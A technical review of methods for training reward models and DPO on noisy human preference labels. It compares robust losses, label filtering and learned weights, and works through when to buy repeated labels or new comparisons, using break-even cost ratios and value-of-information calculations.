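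The sigmoid loss, which Nishimori and colleagues tested, is a simple example. It equals 1 − p, so the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to 1. With random flips, the average loss is

(1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp = (1 − 2ε)(1 − p) + ε

The expected loss on the noisy labels is lowest wherever the clean loss is lowest, so the team doesn't need to know the noise rate ε. The gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.003 for the study-tips label.

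Hölder-DPO, the method from Fujisawa and colleagues, has a working loss of 2p³ − 3p² at its default setting. Here too, the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to a constant. The push from the study-tips label falls to about 0.00005.

These losses are a poor fit for comparisons on which people disagree. Suppose that 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer B. Ordinary training stops widening the score gap between them when the model gives A a probability of 70%, because the labels for A and the labels for B then cancel out. Under either of the losses above, a label for A and a label for B have equal and opposite effects at any score gap, so the more numerous labels for A would keep widening the gap until the model was almost certain of A. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their losses recover which response is better but not by how much.

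Hölder-DPO can also flag suspect labels. After training, it uses the probabilities the model assigns to the labels to estimate what share are wrong, then flags that share, starting with the least probable. Fujisawa and colleagues tested this on comparisons of movie reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. At the default setting, the method estimated 24% noise and found about 55% of the flips, and 93% of the labels it flagged were wrong. A more aggressive setting estimated 41% noise and found about 86% of the flips, but only 83% of the labels it flagged were wrong. A team working with real data wouldn't know which setting to trust.

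The method assumes that the true preferences would almost never produce a flipped label. That assumption is reasonable for clear comparisons but not for close ones, which the researchers had removed from the movie-review data.

On HH-RLHF without any added label flips, Hölder-DPO estimated a noise rate of about 25%. Removing the labels it flagged improved every training method tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. Many of the removed comparisons had prompts that a model should refuse, but both responses answered them. Asking another person to judge these comparisons would probably waste money, because neither response is good and the team needs a better one.

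### Filtering by score gap

Filtering relies on the same kind of judgment as reweighting but removes labels completely. One filter drops close comparisons, which labelers often get wrong. Xu and colleagues used this filter to get a cleaner starting point for their experiments, cutting UltraFeedback from 61,100 comparisons to 42,400. Another filter drops labels that contradict a reward model's scores.

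Whether to drop a label that contradicts the scores should depend on the size of the score gap. Suppose the scores are accurate and random errors flip 20% of labels. A label that contradicts a gap of 3 has an 83% chance of having been flipped. For a gap of 1, the chance is only 40%, so the label more likely reflects a real minority preference. A filter that drops every contradictory label would remove many of these preferences and make people seem to agree more than they do.

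Pan and colleagues filter labels by comparing each one with the model's predictions for texts similar in meaning to the labeled one, then leaving out the labels that fit worst. The team using the filter has to choose what share of labels to keep, and about 1 − ε worked best. On a safety dataset with added label flips, the filter reduced a reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057, while the best of 15 other denoising methods reached 0.062. These labels were on single responses, so the result may not carry over fully to comparisons.

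Pan and colleagues warn that their filter may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern, as they would if most labelers rewarded length.

### Learning weights from trusted labels

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, avoid guessing what a bad label looks like. Their method needs a small set of trusted comparisons and works in four steps:

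1. Give every training label a weight of 1 and train a reward model.
2. Calculate how a slightly higher weight on each label would have changed the model's loss on the trusted set.
3. Raise the weights that would have reduced this loss and lower those that would have increased it.
4. Train again with the new weights, and repeat.

A weight can fall to zero but not below, so this method can drop a label but can't flip it.

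The researchers reweighted 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbot responses. The trusted set had 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, which qualified people had labeled or software had checked. On separate comparisons of the same kind, reweighting lowered the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gave every response a 50% chance of being preferred would have a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little useful for these subjects.

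Some of this gain does not come from correcting noise, because the method can raise the weight of votes on technical questions for their relevance, even if those votes are no more accurate than the rest. A better test of noise repair is an experiment that added comparisons Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Reweighting offset the damage in almost every mixture.

The trusted set can be small. In one experiment, researchers could train directly on trusted comparisons or use them to set the weights of about 33,000 Arena votes. At every total they tried, the best approach was to use 250 trusted comparisons to set the weights and train on the rest. A team can also save computing time by learning the weights on a small model and reusing them on a larger one. But if the people who labeled the trusted set share a bias, the weights will favor other labels with the same bias.

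*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) also found outside information most useful in tests on safety data with up to 40% of labels flipped. Robust methods that relied on the corrupted labels still got much worse at high noise. A version that also used a separate reward model, whose scores didn't depend on those labels, did best at every flip rate.

### How large the gains are

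Most of the large gains come from experiments in which researchers flipped labels themselves:

| Method and source | Flips added | Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased loss, tested by Nishimori and colleagues | 40%, random | win rate | 79.6% | 79.7% |
| Sigmoid loss, same test | 40%, random | win rate | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| Sigmoid loss, same test | none | win rate | 84.5% | 85.8% |
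| Hölder-DPO, Fujisawa and colleagues | 40%, random | win rate | 60.2% | 64.7% |
| FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues | 40%, depending on content | win rate | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| FA-DPO, smaller model | none | win rate | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| Learned weights, Driss and colleagues | none | loss (lower is better) | 0.663 | 0.557 |

The win rates aren't comparable between papers, which used different models, data and opponents.

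The unbiased loss has the strongest theoretical support, but its experimental results are mixed. In the original paper, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews with 40% of labels flipped. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, and the unbiased loss reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels produced. On HH-RLHF without added flips, the unbiased loss also did better than ordinary DPO, while label smoothing did worse. But Nishimori and colleagues found almost no benefit on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, even though they gave the method the exact rate of added flips. Fujisawa and colleagues found it slightly worse than ordinary DPO on a multilingual chat dataset.

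This may be because random flips shrink the score gaps but rarely reverse them, so ordinary training already learns which responses are better. There may also be little damage to repair. In the test by Nishimori and colleagues, flipping 40% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's win rate on HH-RLHF by only about 5 points.

FA-DPO's large gain probably depends on the test. The researchers generated flips from features like those the method uses to detect them, so its assumptions about the noise were roughly correct. With no added flips, it was no better than ordinary DPO at producing good responses on UltraFeedback. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a somewhat harder test, with flips that favored shorter responses. Its method, which reduces the influence of comparisons whose score gaps are fragile, beat other robust methods without using a model of the noise. Those flips were artificial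 too, so the result doesn't show how well the method would handle a bias that real labelers share.

### When reweighting is enough

Reweighting is a good choice when a team has plenty of data and the errors are moderate and mostly random. With 20% noise, Arena's 155,577 votes would carry about as much information as 56,000 clean ones. If a reward model trained on half the data is nearly as good as one trained on all of it, the information lost to noise probably matters little. The team could try a sigmoid loss, which doesn't require an estimate of the noise rate, and keep it if the resulting model scores better on a trusted test set than one trained the ordinary way.

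Reweighting may be the only choice when nobody suitable can judge the comparisons again. The original voters may be anonymous, the conversations may be private, or the questions may need experts who have no time. If the team can get even a few hundred careful judgments on similar comparisons, learning weights from them is likely to help more than correcting for the noise rate alone.

Reweighting can't turn a small, noisy dataset into a good one. In a specialized dataset, 2,000 labels with 40% noise carry only about as much information as 80 clean ones. Even a very large dataset won't help when most labelers make the same mistake, because the correct judgment has to come from someone who doesn't make that mistake.

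## Another label or a new comparison

A team with money for 3,000 labels could collect one label on each of 3,000 comparisons (single labeling) or three labels on each of 1,000 (repeated labeling). Single labeling gives the model more examples, but with noisier labels. The better choice depends largely on the cost ratio, ρ, which is the cost of producing a new unlabeled comparison divided by the cost of one label. If a prompt and two responses cost as much to produce as three labels, ρ is 3.

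### What a majority vote buys

Suppose that each labeler is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that the team takes the majority of 2N + 1 votes. The majority is right when at most N votes are wrong, so its accuracy q is

q = Σ C(2N + 1, i) p^(2N + 1 − i) (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N

Here i is the number of wrong votes, and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways to choose which votes are wrong. For three labelers, the formula simplifies to 3p² − 2p³.

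| One labeler | Majority of three | Majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Going from one vote to three raises the accuracy of the majority label by almost 10 percentage points when labelers are 80% accurate, but by only 2.5 points when they are 55% accurate. Going from three votes to five always adds less than going from one to three.

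Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) point out in *Get Another Label?* that a majority can also be less accurate than its best member. Ana, Ben and Chloe from the earlier example are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their majority is right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than Ana alone. If Ana has the time, having her label three different comparisons is much more useful than having all three people label the same one.

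### Experiments with free and costly examples

Sheng and colleagues compared the two strategies on 12 classification datasets, for tasks such as identifying spam. They hid the correct labels and simulated labelers who gave the right answer with probability p. They then trained decision trees, which classify an example through a series of simple checks on its features, and tested the trees on examples with correct labels.

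When new examples were free, the better strategy depended on the noise and on how many examples the tree already had. On a mushroom dataset with p at 0.6, adding votes to a fixed set of 100 examples worked better than labeling new ones. With p at 0.8 and a fixed set of 50, labeling new examples worked better, because the extra votes soon made those 50 labels almost perfect, but 50 examples were too few to learn the task.

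*Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, a 2010 extension by Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, collected ten labels for each mushroom example it used. At p = 0.6, this beat single labeling even when new examples were free. However, single labeling ran out of mushroom examples well before repeated labeling had spent its budget, so the comparison was unequal from then on.

Repeated labeling had a clearer advantage when a new example cost three times as much as a label. An example with five votes then cost 8 units and an example with one vote cost 4, so the same budget covered only half as many examples with repeated labeling. At p = 0.6, majority voting still produced more accurate trees on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. The advantage grew as examples became more expensive relative to labels.

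Sheng and colleagues also tried keeping all the votes, so an example with a 3–2 vote entered training with both labels, weighted 60:40. At p = 0.6, this did at least as well as the majority label on every dataset and better on most, but at p = 0.8 it had no advantage.

This is probably because a majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. At p = 0.6, if both answers are equally likely beforehand, the winning side is right 88% of the time after a 5–0 vote but only 60% of the time after a 3–2 vote. More than half of all votes are 3–2, so majority labels make many weak guesses look certain. At p = 0.8, only about a quarter of votes are 3–2, and the winning side of a 4–1 vote is right 98% of the time, so weighting the two answers 80:20 is too cautious.

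### Why single labeling often wins

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, argued that repeated labeling should not be the default. They used 12 datasets and simulated labelers, and assumed that new examples were free. They trained a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features and can draw only a straight boundary between two classes. When labelers were right 55% of the time, repeated labeling gave the more accurate model on 5 of the 12 datasets. It did better when labelers were right 75% of the time, but still gave the less accurate model on some datasets.

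This test was fairly generous to repeated labeling, because Lin and colleagues stopped collecting votes once the majority was settled. With a limit of three votes, for example, they collected a third only if the first two disagreed.

They explain the mixed results by three factors: the expressiveness of the model, the accuracy of the labelers and the size of the budget.

An expressive model can fit many patterns, including patterns in the errors. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who counts as a senior citizen from noisy labels. If the model can only choose one cutoff age, it will probably end up near 65, because scattered errors hardly move the cutoff. Labeling more people then helps to place it exactly. A model that can draw any number of boundaries might make an exception for a mislabeled 30-year-old.

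In their simulations with 500 labels and 75% accuracy, logistic regression did best with single labels, while decision trees and random forests did best with repeated ones. At p = 0.55, repeated labeling did better only on the five datasets with at least 100 features. With that many features, even a simple model has many ways to fit noise.

In the simulations, repeated labeling helped most when labelers were moderately accurate, at around 65–75%. Very accurate labelers make few errors to correct. When labelers are only 55% accurate, the majority of three labels is still wrong almost as often as a single label.

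A larger budget favored single labeling. Lin and colleagues trained decision trees on simulated data with 50 features. Repeated labeling did better at first, but single labeling overtook it at about 4,000 labels when label accuracy p was 0.55 and at about 60,000 when p was 0.75. Individual errors can easily distort a tree trained on few examples. With enough examples, random errors mostly cancel out, and each new example still improves the tree. Single labeling needed more labels to catch up at p = 0.75 because extra votes improve labels much faster at that accuracy.

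### How the two sets of results fit together

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees, which benefit most from cleaner labels, and most of their datasets had fewer than 5,000 examples. Their strongest results also came from experiments in which new examples were expensive. Lin and colleagues report in a footnote that when they trained decision trees on their own 12 datasets, repeated labeling tended to do better on all of them. But those trees were less accurate than logistic regression, so a team whose model improves with repeated labels might gain more by changing the model.

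A reward model can memorize wrong labels, which would favor repeated labeling. But accuracy can peak before the model has fitted most of the errors, as it did on HH-RLHF. Stopping early, or using a loss that ignores implausible labels, should therefore make single labeling safer. Single labeling caught up at 4,000 and 60,000 labels on a small artificial task, so those numbers aren't useful targets for preference data.

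A larger budget can also favor quality over quantity. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested language models with weak labels priced at 10 cents and accurate ones priced at $1. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, and buying only accurate ones worked best above $1,024. Those larger budgets covered enough accurate labels to bring the model close to its best performance, so there was little reason to accept more errors in exchange for more examples.

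Simulated labelers make independent errors, which real people may not. Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues (2023), in *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?*, used real repeated labels to train models that locate objects in images. They divided the same number of annotations in different ways and measured average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Images | Annotation budget | One label per image | Repeated labels |
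| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 15,000 | 13.4 | 13.4 with three per image |
| Historical documents | 1,922 | 42.7 | 41.1 with two per image |

The radiologists often disagreed about X-rays with possible abnormalities, and repeated labeling did no harm on those images. The document annotators agreed on almost everything, so a second label mostly took money away from labeling new images. The choice of annotators mattered about as much. When the researchers left out one group of document annotators at a time, the model did best without the largest group, which had supplied 38% of the annotations.

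One argument for repeated labeling is that it shows who is accurate. Dawid-Skene estimation can't do this with one label per example. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, get around this by comparing labelers with the model:

1. Train a model on the single labels.
2. Estimate each labeler's error rates by treating the model's predictions as correct.
3. Train again, giving more weight to accurate labelers, and repeat.

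"Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data" proves that when unlabeled examples cost nothing and labelers are above a certain accuracy, it is better to label many examples once than to label fewer examples several times. Its method needs many labels from each person and, like Dawid-Skene estimation, will tend to rate people with unusual preferences as inaccurate.

### A break-even for preference data

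A label with error rate ε carries roughly (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean label, or 0.36 at ε = 0.2. A majority vote of three such labels is right 89.6% of the time, so its share is about (2 × 0.896 − 1)², or 0.627. If new comparisons cost nothing beyond their labels, 3,000 labels on separate comparisons carry about as much information as 1,080 clean labels, while the same 3,000 labels grouped into 1,000 majority votes carry only as much as 627.

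When comparisons cost money, one with a single label costs ρ + 1, measured in labels, and one with three labels costs ρ + 3. Three labels give more information for the money when

0.627 / (ρ + 3) > 0.36 / (ρ + 1), or ρ > 1.7

The same calculation works for other noise rates and for two variations. One is to stop when two people agree, as Lin and colleagues did. This always gives the same verdict as a full vote of three, but at ε = 0.2 it takes only 2.32 labels on average. The other variation is to keep all three votes and weight the two labels by their share of the vote. The table shows how high ρ must be for each approach to beat single labeling:

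| Noise rate ε | Majority of three | Stop when two agree | Keep all three votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Stopping early always lowers the threshold. Keeping the votes is better than taking a full majority when labels are very noisy and worse when they are fairly accurate, which matches what Sheng and colleagues found with five votes. If new comparisons are free, single labeling is best at every noise rate in the table.

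A team that already has one label on each comparison can buy either a second label or a new comparison. If it picks old comparisons at random and keeps both labels, the second label is the better buy when ρ is above about 3.6, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively, at the four noise rates in the table.

The pilot's agreement rate, a, is enough to estimate how many votes to collect. If training keeps all the votes, the best number per comparison is about

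√(2ρ(1 − a) / (2a − 1))

With 75% agreement, this equals √ρ, so the team should collect two labels per comparison when ρ is 4 and three when ρ is 9. With 63% agreement, the figure Wu cites for HH-RLHF, the team should collect three when ρ is only 3. If the result is below 1, one label per comparison is best.

These numbers are approximate, partly because the (1 − 2ε)² rule describes only close comparisons. Where 90% of careful labelers would agree, the threshold for a majority of three at ε = 0.2 falls from 1.7 to about 0.6, because rare errors distort a clear preference more. The calculation also ignores variety. A reward model that has never seen a medical question may learn more from one noisy medical comparison than from a perfect label on another cooking question. Finally, the calculation assumes independent errors, so it will overstate how much extra votes help if most labelers reward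 length.

### When a majority exaggerates

A majority label exaggerates the preference when people disagree about a comparison. If 70% of people prefer response A, single labels train the model to predict that A wins 70% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. A majority of five would choose A 84% of the time and raise the gap to 1.6, even though nobody's preference has changed.

A simulation in *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) shows the same effect. People classify texts into three categories, and a researcher estimates how their answers depend on features of the text. With 500 judgments, the researcher can collect one vote on each of 500 texts or five votes on each of 100. When the researcher used only the human labels, the typical error in the estimates was 3.75 percentage points with one vote per text and 8.24 with five.

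Wang and Li warn that the errors behind this large apparent advantage for single labeling aren't directly comparable, because one vote measures what an individual would say and five votes measure which answer would win a vote. The winning answer depends about 40% more strongly on the features of the text than an individual's answer does. After an adjustment for this, the five-vote error is still about 1.6 times as large as the one-vote error, which is plausible because the simulation treated new texts as free.

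For preference data, it is therefore safer to store each person's vote separately, even if the team plans to train on majorities. The team can calculate a majority later, but it can't recover a 3–2 split from a single combined label. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that training on separate votes beats majority voting when the model's assumptions are right, but that majority voting can hold up better when they are wrong.

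### What a new comparison costs

For ordinary chat data, ρ is usually close to zero. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a large preference dataset, estimates that each human-annotated comparison cost 10 to 70 cents and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. If a team already has plenty of prompts and a language model can write two responses for half a cent, ρ is at most 0.05, which is below every threshold in the table, so single labeling is the better choice.

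More comparisons help only if their labels are reasonably good. In a test from the same project, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a smaller starting set hardly improved the reward model. The team also needs to check that new prompts aren't just rewordings of existing ones. Rewordings are easy to produce, but labeling a thousand of them would be much like labeling the original question a thousand times.

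The cost ratio is higher when people have to write the prompts. Suppose a team wants examples of a rare case, such as a user who hints at a medical emergency. If a worker needs six minutes to write a realistic prompt and one minute to judge the responses, ρ is about 6. At a noise rate of 20%, the team should collect about three labels per comparison.

When data is private, the number of prompts may be fixed. A hospital might have permission to use 500 patient conversations and no way to get more. It could still create new comparisons cheaply by having a model write more pairs of responses to the same prompts. These would help a reward model learn what makes a good answer to those patients, but would help little with patients who have other problems. After a few pairs per prompt, more votes on the existing comparisons may well be more useful than new pairs.

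Expert work can raise or lower ρ. If a doctor needs 15 minutes to write a case and 5 minutes to judge two answers to it, ρ is 3, which favors repeated labeling unless the doctors are very accurate. But if the cases already exist and only the judging needs a doctor, ρ is close to zero. The model will then usually learn more if the money for a second opinion pays for a doctor's judgment on a different case, even when the questions are difficult and each opinion is expensive.

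The same applies to comparisons between long pieces of work by AI agents. Two attempts at a programming task might cost several dollars in computing, far more than a label on a chat response, but ρ is still low if an engineer needs an hour to judge them.

### Labels for testing

A test set needs some repeated labels whatever ρ is, because the team has to know how far to trust its results. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model will score only 80%, and one whose true accuracy is 90% will score 74%. The team can correct for this if it knows the noise rate, which it needs repeated labels to estimate. Lin and colleagues go further and treat high accuracy as essential for all test labels.

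Researchers often use single labels for training and repeated ones for testing. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, uses MultiPref, a dataset with four labels on each comparison, two from experts and two from crowd workers. The researchers trained on one label per comparison, picked at random to imitate ordinary RLHF data, and tested on the majority label.

Repeated labels are usually unnecessary for finding out which of two models is better. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, a team is most likely to pick the better model if it labels as many test examples as possible, once each. They also checked almost five billion combinations of model accuracy, label accuracy and budget by computer, and single labeling was consistently best.

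The reason is similar to the one behind the break-even table. With 20% noise, models that are right 90% and 85% of the time score 74% and 71%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. Taking the majority of three labels per example would widen it to about 4 points. At any noise rate, three labels widen the gap by a factor of at most 1.5, while spending the same money on three times as many examples makes the measurement about 1.7 times as precise.

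The proof has exceptions, including when new examples are costly and when label errors favor the worse model. Dorner and Hardt consider such errors unusual, but they may be fairly common in preference data. If labelers tend to choose longer responses, a reward model with the same bias will score better than it should. A sensible test set would therefore have one label on most comparisons, to rank models, and several careful judgments on each of a few hundred randomly chosen comparisons, to estimate the noise rate and look for shared biases.

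## Working out what one more judgment is worth

The break-even figures for repeated labeling are averages over a whole dataset. To decide about a single comparison, a team can use the value of information, a concept from decision analysis that Ronald Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). It is the expected gain from acting after an observation rather than before it. An observation is worth nothing if no possible result would change what the team does.

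In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rival's bid. Suppose the costs could be anything up to $1 million and the rival's bid anything up to $2 million, with all values equally likely. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its exact costs first would add only about $10,000 to that profit, because the best bid would not change much. Learning the rival's bid instead would add about $281,000, because the company could bid just below it or stay out.

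For a preference label, the observation is another person's verdict, and the action is how the team uses the label in training.

### One judgment on one label

Let q be the current probability that the label is right. If the team knows nothing else about the comparison, q is the accuracy of the person who labeled it. Suppose that training on a correct label is worth V, training on a wrong one costs V, and dropping the label is worth 0. Keeping it is then worth

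qV − (1 − q)V = (2q − 1)V

As long as q is above 0.5, keeping the label is better than dropping or flipping it.

Now the team asks another judge, who is right with probability p, independently of the first. There are four possible outcomes:

| | New judge agrees | New judge disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing label is right | qp | q(1 − p) |
| Existing label is wrong | (1 − q)(1 − p) | (1 − q)p |

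After a disagreement, the label is more likely wrong than right if (1 − q)p is greater than q(1 − p), which simplifies to p > q. In that case the team should go with the new judge whether or not the two agree. The final label is then right with probability p and worth (2p − 1)V, so the new judgment is worth

(2p − 1)V − (2q − 1)V = 2(p − q)V

If q is above p, the team should keep the existing label even if the new judgment disagrees with it. The new judgment can't change the team's decision, so it is worth nothing.

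For example, suppose there are 100 labels with q at 0.6. Of these, 60 are right and 40 are wrong, for a total value of 20V. A judge with 80% accuracy would leave 80 right and 20 wrong, for a value of 60V, so each judgment is worth 0.4V. With q at 0.95, the same judge adds nothing, because even when the judge disagrees with a label, the label still has an 83% chance of being right.

One more judgment is worth only half as much, (p − q)V, to a team that drops labels after a disagreement instead of flipping them. In the example, the two verdicts would agree on 56 of the 100 labels, 48 of them right and 8 wrong, so keeping only those labels is worth 40V.

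### Looking more than one step ahead

By this formula, a second label is worth zero when the second labeler is as accurate as the first (p = q). Second opinions can still be worth collecting, because a majority of three people is more accurate than one person.

The formula can undervalue judgments because it considers only one at a time. Suppose a label has q at 0.85 and judges are right 80% of the time. One disagreement would lower q to 0.59, not enough for the team to flip the label. But a second judgment at that point would be worth 2(0.8 − 0.59)V, or about 0.43V. The first judge will disagree 29% of the time, so a plan to ask a second judge only after a disagreement is worth 0.29 × 0.43V, or about 0.12V. The plan takes 1.29 judgments on average, so it pays if V is more than about 10 times the price of a judgment.

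At q = 0.95, it takes three disagreements in a row to overturn the label. Asking up to three judges, and stopping as soon as one agrees with the label, is worth only 0.036V and takes 1.3 judgments on average. To break even, V would have to be about 36 times the price of a judgment.

The same is true in Howard's bidding example. Knowing both the costs and the rival's bid is worth about $302,000, roughly $10,000 more than the combined value of knowing each alone.

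Looking only a few votes ahead can badly underestimate the value of another judgment. *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz, 2012) describes a system built for Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies from telescope images. The system starts with a prediction from automatic image analysis and decides after each vote whether to ask for another. For some galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row would not have changed the system's answer, so a calculation that looked only a few votes ahead would show no benefit from asking anyone. Even looking 16 votes ahead was often not enough.

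An exact calculation was impossible because the number of possible vote histories grows exponentially, and the average galaxy had 44 votes. Kamar and colleagues instead simulated 2,000 complete histories at each decision and compared stopping now with stopping later. Their most successful version used hindsight to choose the best stopping point in each simulated history. This overestimates the value of asking for another vote, since a real team can't know how the votes will turn out, but it did better than the other methods when votes were cheap.

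They tested the system on 1,000 galaxies by replaying votes that volunteers had already cast, with a reward of $1 for each correct answer. The system reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes, and 47% were enough to match the accuracy of using them all. When votes were expensive, none of the methods did better than relying on the image analysis alone.

The savings would probably be smaller for preference labels. Questions about a galaxy's class usually have a right answer, and the system started with 453 measurements of each image. The test defined the correct answer as the class that at least 80% of voters chose, and counted the remaining galaxies as undecidable. Kamar and colleagues note that experts agreed with this rule more than 90% of the time. In a preference dataset, a system built the same way would learn to predict what most labelers will eventually say, including any mistakes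 they share.

### When to stop asking

If all the judges are equally accurate, opposing votes cancel out and only the lead matters. At 80% accuracy, the leading side is right 80% of the time when it leads by one vote, 94.1% when it leads by two, and 98.5% when it leads by three.

Going from a lead of one to a lead of two takes 1.94 more judgments on average, because some of them will go the other way. The increase in accuracy is worth 2(0.941 − 0.8)V, or 0.28V. If each judgment costs c, it pays to continue when V is above 6.9c. The same calculation gives a stopping rule for other leads and accuracies, counting the existing label as one vote:

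| Stop when one side leads by | Judges 70% accurate | Judges 80% accurate | Judges 90% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 vote | V below 8.5c | V below 6.9c | V below 8.2c |
| 2 votes | 8.5c to 18c | 6.9c to 22c | 8.2c to 60c |
| 3 votes | 18c to 36c | 22c to 77c | 60c to 517c |

A team that pays 50 cents per judgment and values a correct label at $5 should therefore stop collecting judgments at a lead of two. If a correct label is worth $2, the team should keep the single label it has.

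The table assumes all comparisons are equally difficult. Dai, Lin and colleagues point out in *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing* (2013) that when one worker makes a mistake, it is evidence that the question is hard, so the next worker is more likely to make a mistake too. Suppose labelers are right 95% of the time on half of the comparisons and 65% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but after two of them disagree, the comparison is probably a hard one, and a third person will be right only about 70% of the time. A plan to ask a second person, and a third if the first two disagree, is then worth 0.11V instead of 0.19V, so V has to be at least 11.5c to justify it, rather than 6.9c.

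Dai and colleagues built a system that updates its estimates of both the answer and the question's difficulty after each vote. In simulations, they compared it with majority voting that used at least as many votes. The penalty for a wrong answer was 10, 100 or 1,000 times the price of a vote, and the system's advantage grew with the penalty. The advantage was largest on questions of medium difficulty. On easy questions a fixed number of votes worked almost as well, and on very hard ones more votes from the same workers hardly helped.

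Their test with real workers resembles preference labeling. Workers chose the better of two descriptions of an image, for 20 pairs, and three experts supplied the reference answers. Five votes weighted by each worker's estimated accuracy were about as accurate as a majority vote of 11. But with all 45 workers' votes, every method reached only 80% accuracy, because most workers disagreed with the experts on four of the pairs. A stopping rule would soon have stopped collecting votes on those four pairs, with high confidence in the answer the experts considered wrong.

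The same kind of planning can decide what work to buy as well as how many votes to collect. Dai, Mausam and Weld (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows*, applied it to a task in which one worker improves a piece of text and others vote on whether the new version is better. Their planner did much better than fixed routines. Dai reports in *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that the group later tried it with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and got significantly better results than a fixed routine for the same money. The 2013 paper reports cost savings of 30% on this kind of task.

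### When people are divided

If judges have fixed accuracy, a tied vote is always the best place to spend more money, whether the tie is 1–1 or 5–5. This rule works poorly for preference data, where a 5–5 vote suggests that people really disagree.

Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, assume that the share of workers who would choose one side is unknown and varies by item, and they count the majority side as correct. If every share is equally likely before voting, one more vote raises the chance of picking the majority side from 50% to 69% after a 1–1 tie, but only to 61% after a 5–5 tie. If workers were instead 80% accurate on every item, one more vote would raise the chance to 80% after either tie.

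Chen and colleagues recommend setting highly ambiguous items aside when the budget is limited and spending the money on easier ones. For preference data, that should mean keeping the ambiguous comparison but buying no more votes on it, because a vote that stays close is useful evidence of what people want.

Their model also has the one-step problem. After a single vote, there is a 75% chance that the majority agrees with it. A second vote would raise this to 87.5% if it agreed and lower it to 50% if it disagreed, but the probability-weighted average is still 75%. A planner that looks one step ahead would therefore assign the second vote no value. Chen and colleagues avoid this by scoring each item on the better of the two outcomes, here a gain of 12.5 points, and buying the next vote where the score is highest. This takes much less computation than a full plan. In their experiments on simulated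 and real data, their method produced more accurate labels than existing methods for the same budget.

### Weights that can take any value

Some judgments are worth nothing when the team can only keep, drop or flip a label, because they wouldn't change that choice. If the team can give the label any weight, every informative judgment has some value because it changes the weight a little.

In terms of q, the earlier rule says that a noisy label carries information in proportion to (2q − 1)², so if the team weights each label by its reliability, the label is worth about (2q − 1)²V. At q = 0.95, that is 0.81V. A judge who is 80% accurate will agree with the label 77% of the time, which raises its value to 0.95V, and disagree 23% of the time, which lowers it to 0.43V. The average is 0.828V, so the judgment is worth about 0.018V.

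| Probability q that the label is right | One judgment, keep or flip | One judgment, any weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.60V | 0.36V |
| 0.6 | 0.40V | 0.34V |
| 0.7 | 0.20V | 0.27V |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.17V |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.11V |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.018V |

Another judgment can raise or lower q, but on average q stays the same. The value (2q − 1)² curves upward, so the expected gain from an agreement is larger than the expected loss from a disagreement. If the only options are to keep or flip the label, the value is a straight line above q = 0.5, so the expected gain and loss cancel unless a disagreement pushes q below 0.5.

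This matters little when labels are already reliable. At q = 0.95, V would have to be about 55 times the price of a judgment to justify collecting another. The calculation also needs accurate values of q, because a team that overestimates the reliability of its labels will give too little weight to a disagreement.

### Estimating V

The weakest part of this calculation is V, because nobody can observe what one label contributes to a trained model.

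A team with a fixed budget can compare two uses of the same money without knowing V in dollars. A judgment on an old comparison with q = 0.6 is worth 0.4V, while an 80% accurate label on a new comparison is worth 0.6V. If new comparisons are free, the old one has to matter at least 1.5 times as much as the new one to be the better buy, so the team needs to estimate only the ratio between the two values. The team needs V in dollars only to decide how large the budget should be.

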